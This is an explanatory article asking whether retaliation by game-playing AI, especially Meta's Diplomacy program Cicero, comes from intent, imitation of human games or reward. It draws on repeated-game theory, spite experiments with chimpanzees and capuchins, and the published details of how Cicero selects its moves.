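# Retaliation and apparent spite in game-playing AI: intent, imitation or reward

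## What retaliation, spite and intent mean for a game-playing agent

Game-playing AI agents are programs that choose moves in games such as chess, poker or Diplomacy. When an agent faces several opponents, or the same opponent many times, it sometimes attacks whoever attacked it first, and may do so even when it gains nothing. This looks like revenge to a human opponent. It could also be a habit that was rewarded in training, or an imitation of what human players do in the same position, and the move looks the same in each case.

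In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level. Its developers answered questions on Reddit on 8 December 2022. One answer, posted from the team's account, MetaAI_Official, carries the initials of Noam Brown, a researcher on the team. Brown wrote that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score but incurs a penalty for departing from human-like play. When every action has the same expected value, as when the program is sure to lose, it tries to play as a human would, "which may involve retaliating against those that attacked it". So a program built to maximise its score may launch an attack that does not improve that score. Whether the attack counts as revenge or spite depends on what those words mean and on how the program came to choose it.

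### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each command one European power on a map of the continent before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player may keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds, so losing a centre usually means losing a unit. The first player to hold 18 centres wins, or the survivors can agree to a draw. There are no dice and all units have equal strength, so an attack on a defended province succeeds only if other units support it, often units that belong to another player.

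Players therefore bargain in private between turns, then all seven write their orders in secret and reveal them together. No rule binds them to their promises, so a player who has agreed to support a neighbour's attack can invade the neighbour's home centres instead. The victim finds out only when the orders are revealed and cannot respond until the next turn. It must then choose between retaliating and defending itself, because units sent against the traitor cannot guard against the other five players. Late in the game, a player down to one or two centres can no longer win but may still decide who does. If only winning counts, that player has no reason to prefer one move over another, even though its choice can matter greatly to the others.

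### How programs learn to play

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its moves, usually by assigning a probability to each available action. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays, receives a score, and adjusts its policy so that moves that led to better scores than expected become more likely. Many such agents also learn a value function, which estimates the score they can expect from a given position. An agent can learn to retaliate through reinforcement learning without being programmed to. If its training opponents avoid players who retaliate, the games in which it retaliated will tend to end with higher scores, and it will become more likely to retaliate. In self-play, a common training method, these opponents are copies of the agent. Whether retaliation raises the agent's score then depends on how the copies respond, which they learn in the same training.

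Imitation learning needs no score. Developers train a network on records of human games to predict the move that the person made from each position. If people who lost a province to a neighbour usually attacked that neighbour afterwards, the network will give a high probability to the same response, without estimating whether it helps. Developers can also combine the two methods by having the agent pursue a high score but penalising it for straying from an anchor policy, which is learned from human games. Cicero combines them in this way.

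Language models, which learn by predicting text, play more than one role in these games. In Cicero, a language model handles the negotiation, writing messages to fit a plan from a separate planning engine. Meta AI (2022) describes training this model, which has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), first on internet text and then on more than 40,000 human games from webDiplomacy.net. In other experiments, the language model is the player. The experimenter describes the game in words and the model replies with a move. Such a model may have had no training on that game. It has learned to continue human text, which includes both revenge stories and game theory textbooks, and has usually been trained further on answers scored by people or automatic checks, so its habits in a game could come from either stage.

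### Retaliation, reciprocity, costly punishment and spite

Retaliation is a move that harms a player because of that player's earlier harmful move. The term does not imply a motive. Reciprocity is a policy of answering help with help and harm with harm, so it describes a pattern over many moves. Costly punishment and spite concern payoffs, and the table sorts single moves by their effects on the mover and the other player.

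| Effect on the mover | The other player gains | The other player loses |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Mutual benefit | Profitable harm |
| No change | Free help | Costless harm |
| Loss | Costly help | Costly punishment; also spite, if no later gain repays the loss |

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's, for any reason. Spite is the narrower case of harming another player at a loss to oneself that no later gain makes up for. Retaliation has no cell of its own because it depends on what happened earlier. Any move in the right-hand column is retaliation if an earlier harm by the other player caused it.

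Suppose a neighbour betrays a Diplomacy player, who sends two units against the traitor. The traitor loses two centres to a third player, and the attacker loses one of its own that the attack left open to somebody else. If nothing else changes, this is costly punishment, because the attacker gave up a centre to harm the traitor. If the attack also deters the traitor for the rest of the game and so saves the attacker three centres, the attacker gains two overall, and the same orders were profitable harm. If the scoring rule rewards only a win and the attacker was going to lose whatever it did, the attack does not change its payoff, and the harm was costless. An observer who sees only the orders cannot tell which of these descriptions is right.

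The phrase about later gain causes most of the difficulty. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports that spiteful acts, meaning acts with a net cost to both sides, are rare in animals and surprisingly common in people. Few animal cases have been confirmed, partly because biologists can seldom show that an apparently spiteful act will bring no benefit later. Later benefit is easier to rule out in a game, because none can come after the last move.

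A player may also accept a loss to harm a rival because doing so improves its relative standing. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reviewed experiments in which people pay a fee to fine one another, and argued that much of this punishment is a form of competition. The fee is usually smaller than the fine, so the punisher ends up better off relative to the target even if the target never changes its behaviour. In the Diplomacy example, the attacker lost one centre and the traitor lost two, so the attacker gained one relative to the traitor. Punishment of this sort does not require an offence. Raihani and Bshary cite a one-round game about contributions to a common fund in which people who had contributed nothing punished as much as those who had cooperated. Accepting a loss to hurt someone is therefore poor evidence that a person or a program has a grievance.

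Cicero's retaliation, as Brown described it, belongs in the middle row. It doesn't lower Cicero's own score, so strictly it is not spite, though some researchers also use the word for harm that leaves the person doing it no worse off. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others without losing anything themselves, in a way that the victims could not recognise as spite. Most participants were consistent from one trial to the next, and most either held back entirely or did the maximum harm. When people's own payoff is the same either way, their choice seems to reflect a stable trait. When Cicero's options score equally, its choice reflects the bias towards human-like play that its developers built in.

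### Three explanations of one move

The reward explanation is that the agent retaliates because doing so raised its score in training or raises the score it now expects. One can be true without the other. An agent trained on long games, where retaliation deterred its neighbours, may still retaliate on the final turn, when there is nobody left to deter. The attack gains nothing, but rewards from training still explain it. The imitation explanation is that the agent retaliates because people did so in the data it learned from. The intent explanation is that the agent chooses the move because it represents the harm to the other player and aims to cause it.

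Intent needs careful treatment because almost every good move in a competitive game harms someone. A program that takes a rival's centre to reach 18 may aim at the rival's loss, but only as a means. Calling the program malicious implies that the loss is an end, which it would still choose if its own score stayed the same and it had no human habit to copy. Wiegman's *Payback without Bookkeeping*, a philosophical paper on the origins of revenge, draws a similar distinction between assault for the sake of robbery and assault out of anger or vengefulness, where the attacker has no future benefit in view. Wiegman calls the angry kind spiteful, but adds that a spiteful agent in this sense need not be moved by the victim's suffering. The agent just doesn't consider the benefits of payback when deciding. Even in people, then, an attack with no profit in view does not show a wish to make someone suffer.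 For programs, a prior question is what could count as an intention at all, which formal definitions of intent try to settle.

Biologists distinguish between ultimate explanations of a behaviour, which give the reason natural selection favoured it, and proximate explanations, which give the mechanism that produces it in the animal, such as anger or a learned cue. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* examines a dispute about people who cooperate and also punish cheats at their own expense. It finds that researchers in that field pursue the two kinds of explanation fairly independently, though they sometimes confuse them in argument. Knowing why a disposition spread is not enough to establish the motive behind it. Revenge may have evolved because it deters future harm, as many of the theorists Wiegman discusses believe, even if the avenger isn't thinking about deterrence.

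The reward, imitation and intent explanations can all be true of a single attack by a program, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. The reward explanation is about what training favoured, or what a planning program's calculation favours now. The imitation explanation is about where the habit came from, and the intent explanation is about what the agent represents when it moves. For example, a network might learn from human games to attack traitors. Self-play might then strengthen the habit, because traitors back off. The finished network might select the attack using an estimate of the traitor's losses, and no longer favour it if that estimate fell to zero.

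Facts about training can rule out some explanations for apparent spite. A program that never had access to human games or writing cannot be copying people. A network trained only to predict human moves, without ever receiving a score, cannot have learned to retaliate from reward in its own training, although the people it copies may have retaliated because it benefited them. Language models have normally been trained both to predict human writing and to earn reward, so their behavior is the hardest to explain.

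### A test from animal behaviour

Researchers who study animals also have to infer causes from behavior. *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007) reports two studies of captive chimpanzees that show how much a good comparison can reveal. Two apes sat in facing cages about three feet apart, with food on a sliding table between them. One ape could pull a rope that collapsed the table and threw the food where neither could reach it. The researchers varied how the food came to be out of that ape's reach and whether anyone else got to eat it.

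The chimpanzee almost never pulled the rope while it could eat from the table. It pulled about 30% of the time when it could see food but not reach it, and Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* gives the same figure for when another chimpanzee was eating the food. Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* reports that the rate rose to 50% when the other chimpanzee had stolen the food by dragging the table away.

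The apes pulled no more often when a partner was eating than when nobody was, so the 30% rate with a partner eating is not evidence of spite. Apes that resented a partner's good luck should have pulled more often when the partner was there. Frustration at unreachable food would explain both rates. Theft left the ape with a similar loss and the partner with a similar gain, but this time the partner had caused the loss. Jensen and colleagues use "vengeful" to mean a response to that act. According to the Los Angeles Times report *In some ways, chimps found to behave better than humans*, the apes did not pull at all when a human handed their food to the other animal. If Kenneally's figure is right, this is an overstatement, because the apes did pull in that condition, but no more often than they would have anyway.

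In the title, "spiteful" means harming another merely because one is at a disadvantage, which is not the payoff definition. In payoff terms, the apes lost almost nothing by taking revenge beyond the effort of a tug, because the thief already had the food. Kenneally notes that chimpanzees would not throw the food to the floor to punish another while they themselves were eating. The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees retaliate, but no evidence that they will accept a real loss to punish another.

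*Monkeys express spite toward those who have more* (Hathaway, 2016) reports the opposite result for capuchin monkeys tested with the same kind of apparatus. They collapsed a partner's table even when the partner merely had more food. In one condition the experimenter moved the food towards the partner, and in the other the partner could pull it over with a rope. The capuchins punished equally often in both, according to the Yale Daily News, so they seem to have reacted to the unequal outcome regardless of who caused it.

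An agent that attacks thieves and spares others may not be retaliating, because a thief is often also the player in the lead. According to *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, a study of people in games that allowed stealing, someone who harms others to gain status may attack both thieves and non-thieves, but will attack a thief harder when the theft has put the thief ahead. The study's participants in India behaved this way. The chimpanzee experiment avoids this problem by including a condition with the same lead but no theft.

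An experimenter can run this comparison more cleanly on a program than on an ape, by restoring the same position thousands of times and changing only the history that led to it. But the program must have access to that history. A policy whose only input is the present board gives the same move probabilities however the position arose. If it attacks the traitor, the move only resembles retaliation, because it depends on where the traitor's units now stand.

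When the history does affect the response, the comparison identifies the trigger but not how it leads to the response. A chimpanzee that pulls the rope after a theft may want to deprive the thief, may have learned that thieves who lose their food steal less, or may just be furious. Jensen told Live Science that the robbed apes turned into "exploding black balls of rage". A 50% rate of rope-pulling is compatible with any of these explanations.

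## What game theory predicts: when hitting back pays

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show when a player who cares only about its own score should retaliate. If such a player would have made the same attack, the attack is weak evidence of any other motive, such as fury or grievance.

### Permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma

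In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players who meet once will both defect.

Now suppose they meet round after round with no known end, and value a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. This weight, the discount factor, can stand for impatience or for the chance that the game stops. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work through a strategy known as grim trigger, in which both players cooperate until somebody defects and then both defect forever. A player who always cooperates earns

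3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects today gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Defecting gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round, so a player who gives the next round at least half the weight of the current one has no reason to defect. If the reward for defecting alone rises from 5 to 10, the required weight rises to 7/9.

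A player can retaliate this way without ill will. Once each player expects the other to defect, cooperating would earn 0 instead of 1, so punishing the other player is also the best way to limit one's own losses. Wiegman makes the same point about milder strategies, arguing that self-interest is enough to motivate defection, without any spite, when it is the most profitable reply to a defector.

### Tit-for-tat and limited retaliation

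Under permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once and then returns to the strategy, they take turns defecting, and the first defector earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That stream is worth 5/(1 − δ²), which is no better than steady cooperation when δ is at least 2/3.

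Players can also agree to respond to a defection by both defecting for a fixed number of rounds, k, and then cooperating again. Defecting still gains 2 points in the current round, but it now loses 2 points in each of only k later rounds, so cooperation holds when δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1. The table gives the lowest weight on the next round, δ, that sustains cooperation, using general formulas from Magazinnik's lecture *Repeated Games*.

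| Response to a defection | Lowest workable δ |
|---|---|
| Both defect forever | 0.50 |
| Both defect for three rounds | about 0.54 |
| Both defect for two rounds | about 0.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | about 0.67 |
| Both defect for one round | none below 1 |

Three rounds of punishment deter almost as well as permanent punishment. A player that retaliates for a while and then stops may therefore be following a good strategy, and its behavior is not a sign of anger or kindness.

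*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) extends limited retaliation to games with a deadline. The players choose actions in advance, get chances to revise them at random moments, and receive a payoff only for the actions in force when time runs out. If either player departs from the cooperative plan, both defect for a set fraction of the remaining time and then return to the plan. The plan itself becomes less cooperative as the deadline approaches. In simulations, these strategies were more robust to errors than permanent retaliation.

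People's behaviour partly fits these predictions. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) describes an analysis of five laboratory studies in which pairs of people could reward or punish each other over 250 trials. Pairs who more often answered punishment with punishment also rewarded each other more. Punishment that did not depend on the partner's actions was associated with less rewarding.

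Retaliation also protects a player from exploitation, even when it doesn't make the opponent more cooperative. In *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies*, Romano, Saral and De Dreu (2025) simulated populations of 240 agents. Some agents did best when both sides cooperated, while others did best by defecting against a cooperator. Strategies that matched the partner's behaviour spread more easily as agents who gained most from defecting became more common. So an agent that learned to play among exploiters may retaliate readily for reasons that have little to do with its current opponent.

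### When the last round is known

Everything so far depends on there being a later round. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. Cooperating in round nine then earns no reward in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and so on back to round one. Magazinnik shows that the same reasoning applies whenever a game with only one equilibrium is repeated a finite number of times. An equilibrium is a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing only its own move.

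Punishment in a known last round is informative because it cannot improve the target's later behaviour towards the punisher. But the punishing move must also lower the punisher's own payoff. Defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma is uninformative, since it gives the defector a higher payoff whether or not the other player defected earlier.

The ultimatum game provides a better test. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. When the two play only once, a responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer. *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game* reports that about half of responders reject offers below 30% of the sum. They might do so to get a better offer later, but *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* notes that this strategic explanation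 fails when the two players are unlikely to meet again.

Even when deterrence is ruled out, people can have more than one motive for punishing. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) compared people's rejections with their choices in a dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. Its two large experiments found two groups of punishers that could not have been distinguished by their rejections alone. One group divided money fairly when in charge, and the other behaved spitefully.

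Some last-round punishment is also compatible with pure self-interest. Magazinnik describes a two-round game with two equilibria, one that gives each player 5 points and another that gives each 3. The players can agree to finish on the better one if both behave in the first round and on the worse one if somebody cheats. Cheating gains a player 1 point in the first round but loses 2 in the second, so the agreement holds. After a betrayal, both players end up with less than they could have had, which looks like spite, but neither could do better by changing only its own move. A test for spite therefore needs a last move that lowers the punisher's own score whatever the others do, and researchers have begun testing language models in such games. Even then, a habit learned in longer games could explain the punishment.

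### Threats, and the trouble with carrying them out

A player whose threat works loses nothing by making it, because they never have to carry it out. In the two money-splitting games that McCullough and colleagues compare, people typically give away roughly 28% when the other player has no say and roughly 40% when the other player can reject the offer. The power to reject seems to raise offers even in games where nobody uses it.

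Once an opponent has ignored the threat, though, the victim has already been harmed, and retaliating may only add to that harm. Tit-for-tat has this weakness. With the payoffs above, a victim who hits back gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while one who overlooks the offence goes back to 3 in every round. Overlooking it is better when δ is above 2/3, and below 2/3 the threat does not deter the opponent in the first place. Tit-for-tat therefore deters a patient opponent only if that opponent believes the victim will retaliate, even though a patient victim would do better not to. Game theorists call a threat credible when carrying it out would be in the player's interest at the time.

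Magazinnik describes a repair that Milgrom, North and Weingast proposed in 1990. A player defects only if the other player defected in the previous round without having an offence to punish. The offender cooperates while it is punished for one round, and then both resume cooperation. The punisher earns 5 in that round instead of 3, so it has an incentive to punish, and the retaliation is a kind of compensation. The offender accepts 0 in that round to return to earning 3 per round. This works when δ is at least 2/3.

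A player can also make its threats credible by being the sort who retaliates however much it loses by doing so. Other players then have to take that disposition into account. Convincing them is difficult because, as McCullough and colleagues point out, one act of revenge does not guarantee another. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that states that want to deter war must show they are willing to take revenge even in its closing stage. An attack near the end of a game that hurts the attacker's own position can serve the same purpose if the players will meet again in another game.

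### A grudge carried from game to game

*Grateful Agents and Agents that Hold a Grudge* (Pimentel, 2013) tells a story about five friends who occasionally played a board game of military strategy. The paper does not name the game, but the description fits Risk, in which each player starts with some territories and attacks others to take theirs. In the first game, somebody attacked a player called David. He retaliated and kept attacking that person until the end, even when the attacks did not seem to help him, and neither of them won.

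David behaved the same way in later games. The others noticed and, though they still sometimes attacked him, began to prefer other targets because his constant attacks made it hard to win. Pimentel reports that David was rarely attacked after that and calls this a great advantage. This is one person's recollection of games among friends, with no count of who won, but it shows how an attack that only hurts the attacker's chances in one game can help him in later ones.

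Pimentel also gives a hypothetical example in which three players sit in a circle and each attacks one of the others every round. A player gains 3 points for attacking the neighbour on its left or 2 for attacking the one on its right, and loses 2 each time it is attacked. If everyone attacks left, each player nets 1 point a round. Then one player holds a grudge against its attacker, who sits on its right, and attacks back for the rest of a ten-round set. In Pimentel's sequence of moves, the grudge-holder finishes that set with 7 points instead of 10. In the next set, the attacker targets the third player instead, because the extra point for attacking the grudge-holder is not worth losing 2 to its revenge. The grudge-holder now nets 3 points a round, or 30 over the set, while the third player, who never attacked the grudge-holder, loses 1 point a round.

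The gain depends on the attacker recognising the grudge-holder and expecting it to retaliate again. McCullough and colleagues cite evidence that people respond to this incentive. Victims of an insult retaliate more when an audience has seen it, and the presence of a third person doubles the chance that a street argument between two men turns violent, although some studies find no effect of observers. It is easier to check whether a program has this incentive. If its opponents cannot recognise it in the next game, or if its objective covers only the current game, reputation gives it no reason to hold a grudge now, though training over many games might still have rewarded the habit.

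### Scores that make a player look spiteful

Whether a move is costly depends on what the player is trying to maximise. Suppose a player with 10 coins spends 1 to destroy 4 of a rival's 12, leaving the player with 9 and the rival with 8. This is costly punishment if the player wants as many coins as possible, but if the prize goes to whoever has the most coins at the end, it puts the player in the lead.

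In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player who wants only to win and a player who wants only to see the opponent lose will therefore choose the same moves. If both play well, no record of their games can show which motive each one has.

With three or more players, hurting a rival doesn't always help the attacker. Suppose three players divide a prize in proportion to their strength. One gives up 2 percentage points of its own share to cut a rival's by 10, and all 12 go to the third player, who did nothing. The attacker has gained on its target but fallen further behind the third player. A player that cares only about its own share should leave the rival alone. Games with several players, such as Diplomacy, are therefore more useful than chess for studying spite, although an attacker may have misjudged who would benefit.

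A player who is certain to lose, and who scores only for a win, is indifferent between its moves. Every move, and any random choice among them, is a best reply to whatever the others do. Attacking its betrayer, helping its betrayer win and doing nothing useful are therefore all consistent with the theory. In a program, the choice could depend on the order in which the code lists the moves, a small error in the value function or, in Cicero's case, its tendency to stay close to its anchor policy. A losing player also loses nothing by carrying out a threat, so its neighbours have some reason to fear its threats. But they can't be sure it will retaliate, because it also loses nothing by sparing the traitor.

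### Putting a price on harm

A simple formula makes the preference for harm explicit:

utility = own payoff − α × the other player's payoff.

Utility here is whatever the player's choices maximise, and α is the most of its own payoff that the player would give up to take one unit from the other player. At α = 0 the player is indifferent to the other's payoff. At α = 0.25 it will give up as much as 1 point to destroy 4 of the other's, and at α = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two scores. A player with a negative α will give up points to help the other. McCullough and colleagues use a similar quantity, the welfare tradeoff ratio, for the weight that one person gives to another's welfare. This ratio can fall below zero, as when people sacrifice some of their own welfare to harm an enemy, and a negative ratio corresponds to a positive α.

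In a zero-sum game, the opponent's payoff is −*x*, so utility becomes *x* + α*x*, or (1 + α)*x*. Every α of zero or more ranks the moves in the same order, so a player's choices don't show which of these values applies. In the ultimatum game, choices do put limits on α. Someone offered 3 out of 10 gets a utility of 3 − 7α by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so rejecting makes sense if α is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

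That inference depends on the formula being right. *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game* describes a different account, in which people reject low offers because they dislike getting less than the proposer more than they value the small sum. Such people would not pay to harm someone poorer than themselves, whereas a player with a fixed α of 0.43 would if the price were low enough. An experimenter has to vary which player has more money to tell the two accounts apart.

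A fixed α applies equally to players who have done no harm, so it is not retaliation either. It also makes cooperation harder to sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula raises the minimum weight players must place on the next round for the threat of permanent retaliation to work from 1/2 to (2 + 3α)/(4 + α). This minimum is 7/9 at α = 0.5 and reaches 1 at α = 1, where no threat of later defection can sustain cooperation. A grudge is better described by an α that stays at zero until another player attacks, then rises for that player alone. Developers have written Diplomacy programs that behave roughly this way towards players who break agreements.

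A planner with α written into it does weigh the other player's loss, but an α estimated from an agent's moves only summarises those moves, and a learned habit could produce the same number. Lost positions are especially easy to misread. If every move gives the player the same payoff, an α of 0.001 is enough to decide the choice, so a very faint preference for harm would produce consistent attacks, as would any other faint bias towards attacking.

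### Populations in which spite survives

A strategy of giving up payoff to harm others should die out when more successful strategies spread, but *The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) shows conditions under which it survives. In the paper's simulations, players use a reduced ultimatum game with only two possible offers, an even split or an unfair one that leaves the responder 10%. Spiteful players make unfair offers and reject any they receive. When players meet at random, selection eliminates this strategy, and in about 71% of simulated populations everyone ends up making and accepting unfair offers.

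The result changes if players meet others who use a different strategy more often than chance would produce (negative assortment), because spite then mainly harms competitors. Spite can spread when negative assortment is greater than the actor's loss divided by the victim's loss. When a responder rejects the unfair offer, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9, so the threshold is 1/9. Small populations have some negative assortment because nobody plays against themselves, and it exceeds 1/9 in populations of fewer than ten.

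At a level of 0.15, about 73% of the simulated populations settled into a mixture of spiteful players and players who make fair offers but accept anything. Fair offers also rose to about 61%, from 29% when players met at random, because a spiteful player who rejects an even split loses as much as it destroys. Forber and Smead do not regard these rejections as punishment in the usual sense. The players who reject unfair offers also make them, so they are not really enforcing a rule.

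Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, produced spite without negative assortment. Their prejudiced players offer more to and demand less from each other, and do the reverse with everyone else. The offers and demands start at either 10% or 50%, and a single number sets how far prejudice shifts them. Spite jumps once the shift reaches 20 percentage points, half the gap between the low and high values. In populations of 100 under strong selection, about half the players become spiteful.

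Two spiteful players normally reject each other's offers, because each offers 10% and demands 50%. The jump occurs because, at a shift of 20 points, both the offer and the demand become 30%, so they can deal with each other while still refusing low offers from outsiders. The jump disappeared when Patra and colleagues removed the favouritism towards one's own kind and kept only the hostility to outsiders.

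The players in this model meet once and remember nothing, so none of them can retaliate. Spite can therefore spread even when no player has a grievance, and retaliation doesn't need spite to spread either. Both models define spite only by offers and rejections, so a strategy that survives in them need not involve a wish to hurt anyone.

### What revenge is for and what the avenger wants

McCullough and colleagues argue that human revenge evolved to deter. On their account, an offence shows that the offender puts too little weight on the victim's welfare, and by taking revenge the victim teaches the offender, and anyone watching, to be more careful. They define revenge as harm done in response to harm, by a mental system that natural selection favoured because it deterred further harm. Anger at a stranger on the road still counts as revenge, although it deters nobody, because the system evolved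 among people who would meet again.

Wiegman separates the benefits of revenge from the avenger's aim, and doubts that revenge originally served to deter a particular offender. McCullough and colleagues' account requires the victim to distinguish deliberate from accidental harm, which few animals show any sign of doing. Yet even rats that have never fought before will attack intruders in their territory, and may go on for almost an hour if the intruder cannot escape. By then the intruder is on the defensive, and a rat that has lost one fight is already more likely to give way in the next. If the purpose were to deter the intruder, most of the attack would be wasted.

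Wiegman's alternative starts from contests won by whoever holds out longest. Between equal rivals, the losses from fighting cancel out the whole value of the prize on average. If both instead let the first arrival keep the prize, each can expect to average half its value over many contests. This arrangement lasts only if owners fight hard against rivals who ignore it. Wiegman suggests that payback began as this kind of enforcement, which stops rule-breaking strategies from spreading through a population even when the individual owner never regains what it lost by fighting. The rat evidence does not settle the dispute because, as Wiegman concedes, evolved motives need not suit their function perfectly, so an instinct for deterrence could also go further than deterrence requires.

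The two accounts differ on why the disposition evolved, but neither requires the avenger to calculate the benefit. The definition of revenge matters more when the avenger is a program. If training favoured retaliation because it deterred opponents, the program's attacks would count as revenge under a definition modelled on that of McCullough and colleagues, whatever the program represents when it moves. They contrast their definition with an older one from the philosopher Jon Elster, who defines revenge as an attempt to make people suffer because they made the avenger suffer. Under Elster's definition, a history of rewarded deterrence is not enough, and one would have to show that the program aims to make the other player suffer.

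## Cicero: copying human players when little is at stake

Cicero's developers published the rule by which it picks its moves, so anyone can use it to check claims about why Cicero retaliates. The rule combines Cicero's expected score with a measure of how likely a person is to make the same move. It has no term for another player's loss. Noam Brown's remark about retaliation in lost positions follows from this rule. There is much less evidence about what Cicero did in actual games.

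### From human games to a move

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained networks on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 include the players' messages. The networks predict the orders people would submit from a given position, and these predictions are the anchor policy. The version Cicero uses during play also takes in recent orders and messages, so its estimate of what a person would do can change when a neighbour breaks a promise.

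Cicero also needs to estimate the value of a position. The record held only about 100,000 final results, too few and too noisy for good estimates, so the developers used self-play. Unrestricted self-play had already produced agents that played badly with people, because copies of one program can settle on conventions that no human shares. The developers therefore penalised the copies for deviating from a fixed anchor policy. The resulting value function uses the current board, the previous board and the latest orders to estimate each of the seven players' expected final score if the game continues in this human-like way.

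On every turn, Cicero predicts what the other six players will do. It uses an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player seeks a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. Each player is supposed to maximise

expected score − λ × distance from the anchor policy.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ. The number λ, the anchor strength, sets the price of departing from human habit. The policy that strikes the best balance gives each action a probability proportional to

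human probability × exp(expected score / λ).

If two actions have the same expected score, piKL predicts them in the same proportions as the anchor policy does. If one is better by λ, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. Brown explained the intuition in Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, saying that people are less likely to make serious mistakes than minor ones.

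Each player's expected score depends on what the others do, so Cicero repeats the calculation 256 times for each opponent and averages the results. Each time, it draws the anchor strengths (λ) at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, to allow for different kinds of player. An advantage of 0.03 in expected score raises the odds of the better action by about a tenth when λ is 0.3, but multiplies them by about ten trillion when λ is 0.001.

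When Cicero chooses its moves, it takes into account the retaliation it predicts from other players. In another answer from the Reddit session, posted by MetaAI_Official, Brown wrote that programs trained purely by self-play could not anticipate "human" behaviours like retaliation, so the team brought in human data. If Cicero invades a neighbour, it can allow for how a person would probably respond.

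Finally, Cicero chooses its own action. It gathers 60 candidates, half from the anchor policy and half from a policy learned in self-play, and keeps the 35 that the anchor policy rates most likely. It then plays the one with the highest value of

expected score + λ × ln(human probability),

where λ is 0.003. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term is a deduction, and it grows as the action becomes rarer among people. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, write that this small weight made Cicero prefer actions consistent with its dialogue when several had similar predicted values. They do not mention retaliation as a purpose.

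When all 35 candidates have the same expected score, Cicero chooses by human probability alone and always plays the most common human choice, whereas people's choices vary. Suppose that 40% of people would attack the player who betrayed them, 35% would defend and 25% would help a third player. Cicero would always attack. If the 40% were split evenly between two different attacks, it would always defend. A count of Cicero's attacks could therefore greatly overstate or understate how often people retaliate in the same position.

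### A player with one centre left

How many points Cicero gives up by copying people depends on how the game turns centres into points. Brown and colleagues confirm that Cicero's games ended after game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring. Each player's share of the score is the square of its centre count divided by the sum of all players' squares. A player who reaches 18 centres takes the whole score.

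Here is an illustrative case. Three players are left on the final turn with 1, 17 and 16 centres, and Cicero holds the single centre. Its score is

1² / (1² + 17² + 16²) = 1/546 ≈ 0.0018.

Suppose Cicero can either defend and certainly keep the centre, or attack the player who betrayed it and certainly lose the centre. Defending is worth 0.0018 more. The attack still comes out ahead if

0.003 × ln(human probability of attacking / human probability of defending) > 0.0018,

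which holds when people attack more than about 1.84 times as often as they defend. If 20% of people would defend and 37% would attack, Cicero attacks and gives up its entire remaining score.

The same rule has a very different effect for a larger power, because under sum-of-squares scoring an extra centre adds more to the score of a player who already has several. For each of four cases, the table gives the score Cicero would give up by choosing the lower-scoring of two actions, and how many times as often as the other action people must play it for Cicero to choose it.

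| What the better action achieves | Score forgone | How many times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps Cicero's only centre (1, 17, 16) | 0.0018 | 1.84 |
| Takes a second centre from the player with 16 | 0.0059 | about 7 |
| Raises Cicero from 5 centres to 6 (5, 15, 14 becomes 6, 15, 13) | 0.028 | about 10,000 |
| Improves a live position by 0.03 | 0.03 | about 22,000 |

The seven players' scores add up to 1, so the average score is about 0.143, and a gap of 0.03 is about a fifth of that. Cicero would give up that much only if it estimated that people almost never choose the better action.

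Scores as low as the one in the example did occur. Of the 82 people who played against Cicero, 14 averaged 0.0000 and another nine averaged between 0.0014 and 0.0042. Cicero averaged 0.258 over 40 games. Brown and colleagues note that it was almost never eliminated early, so it may not have spent many turns in positions like the one in the example.

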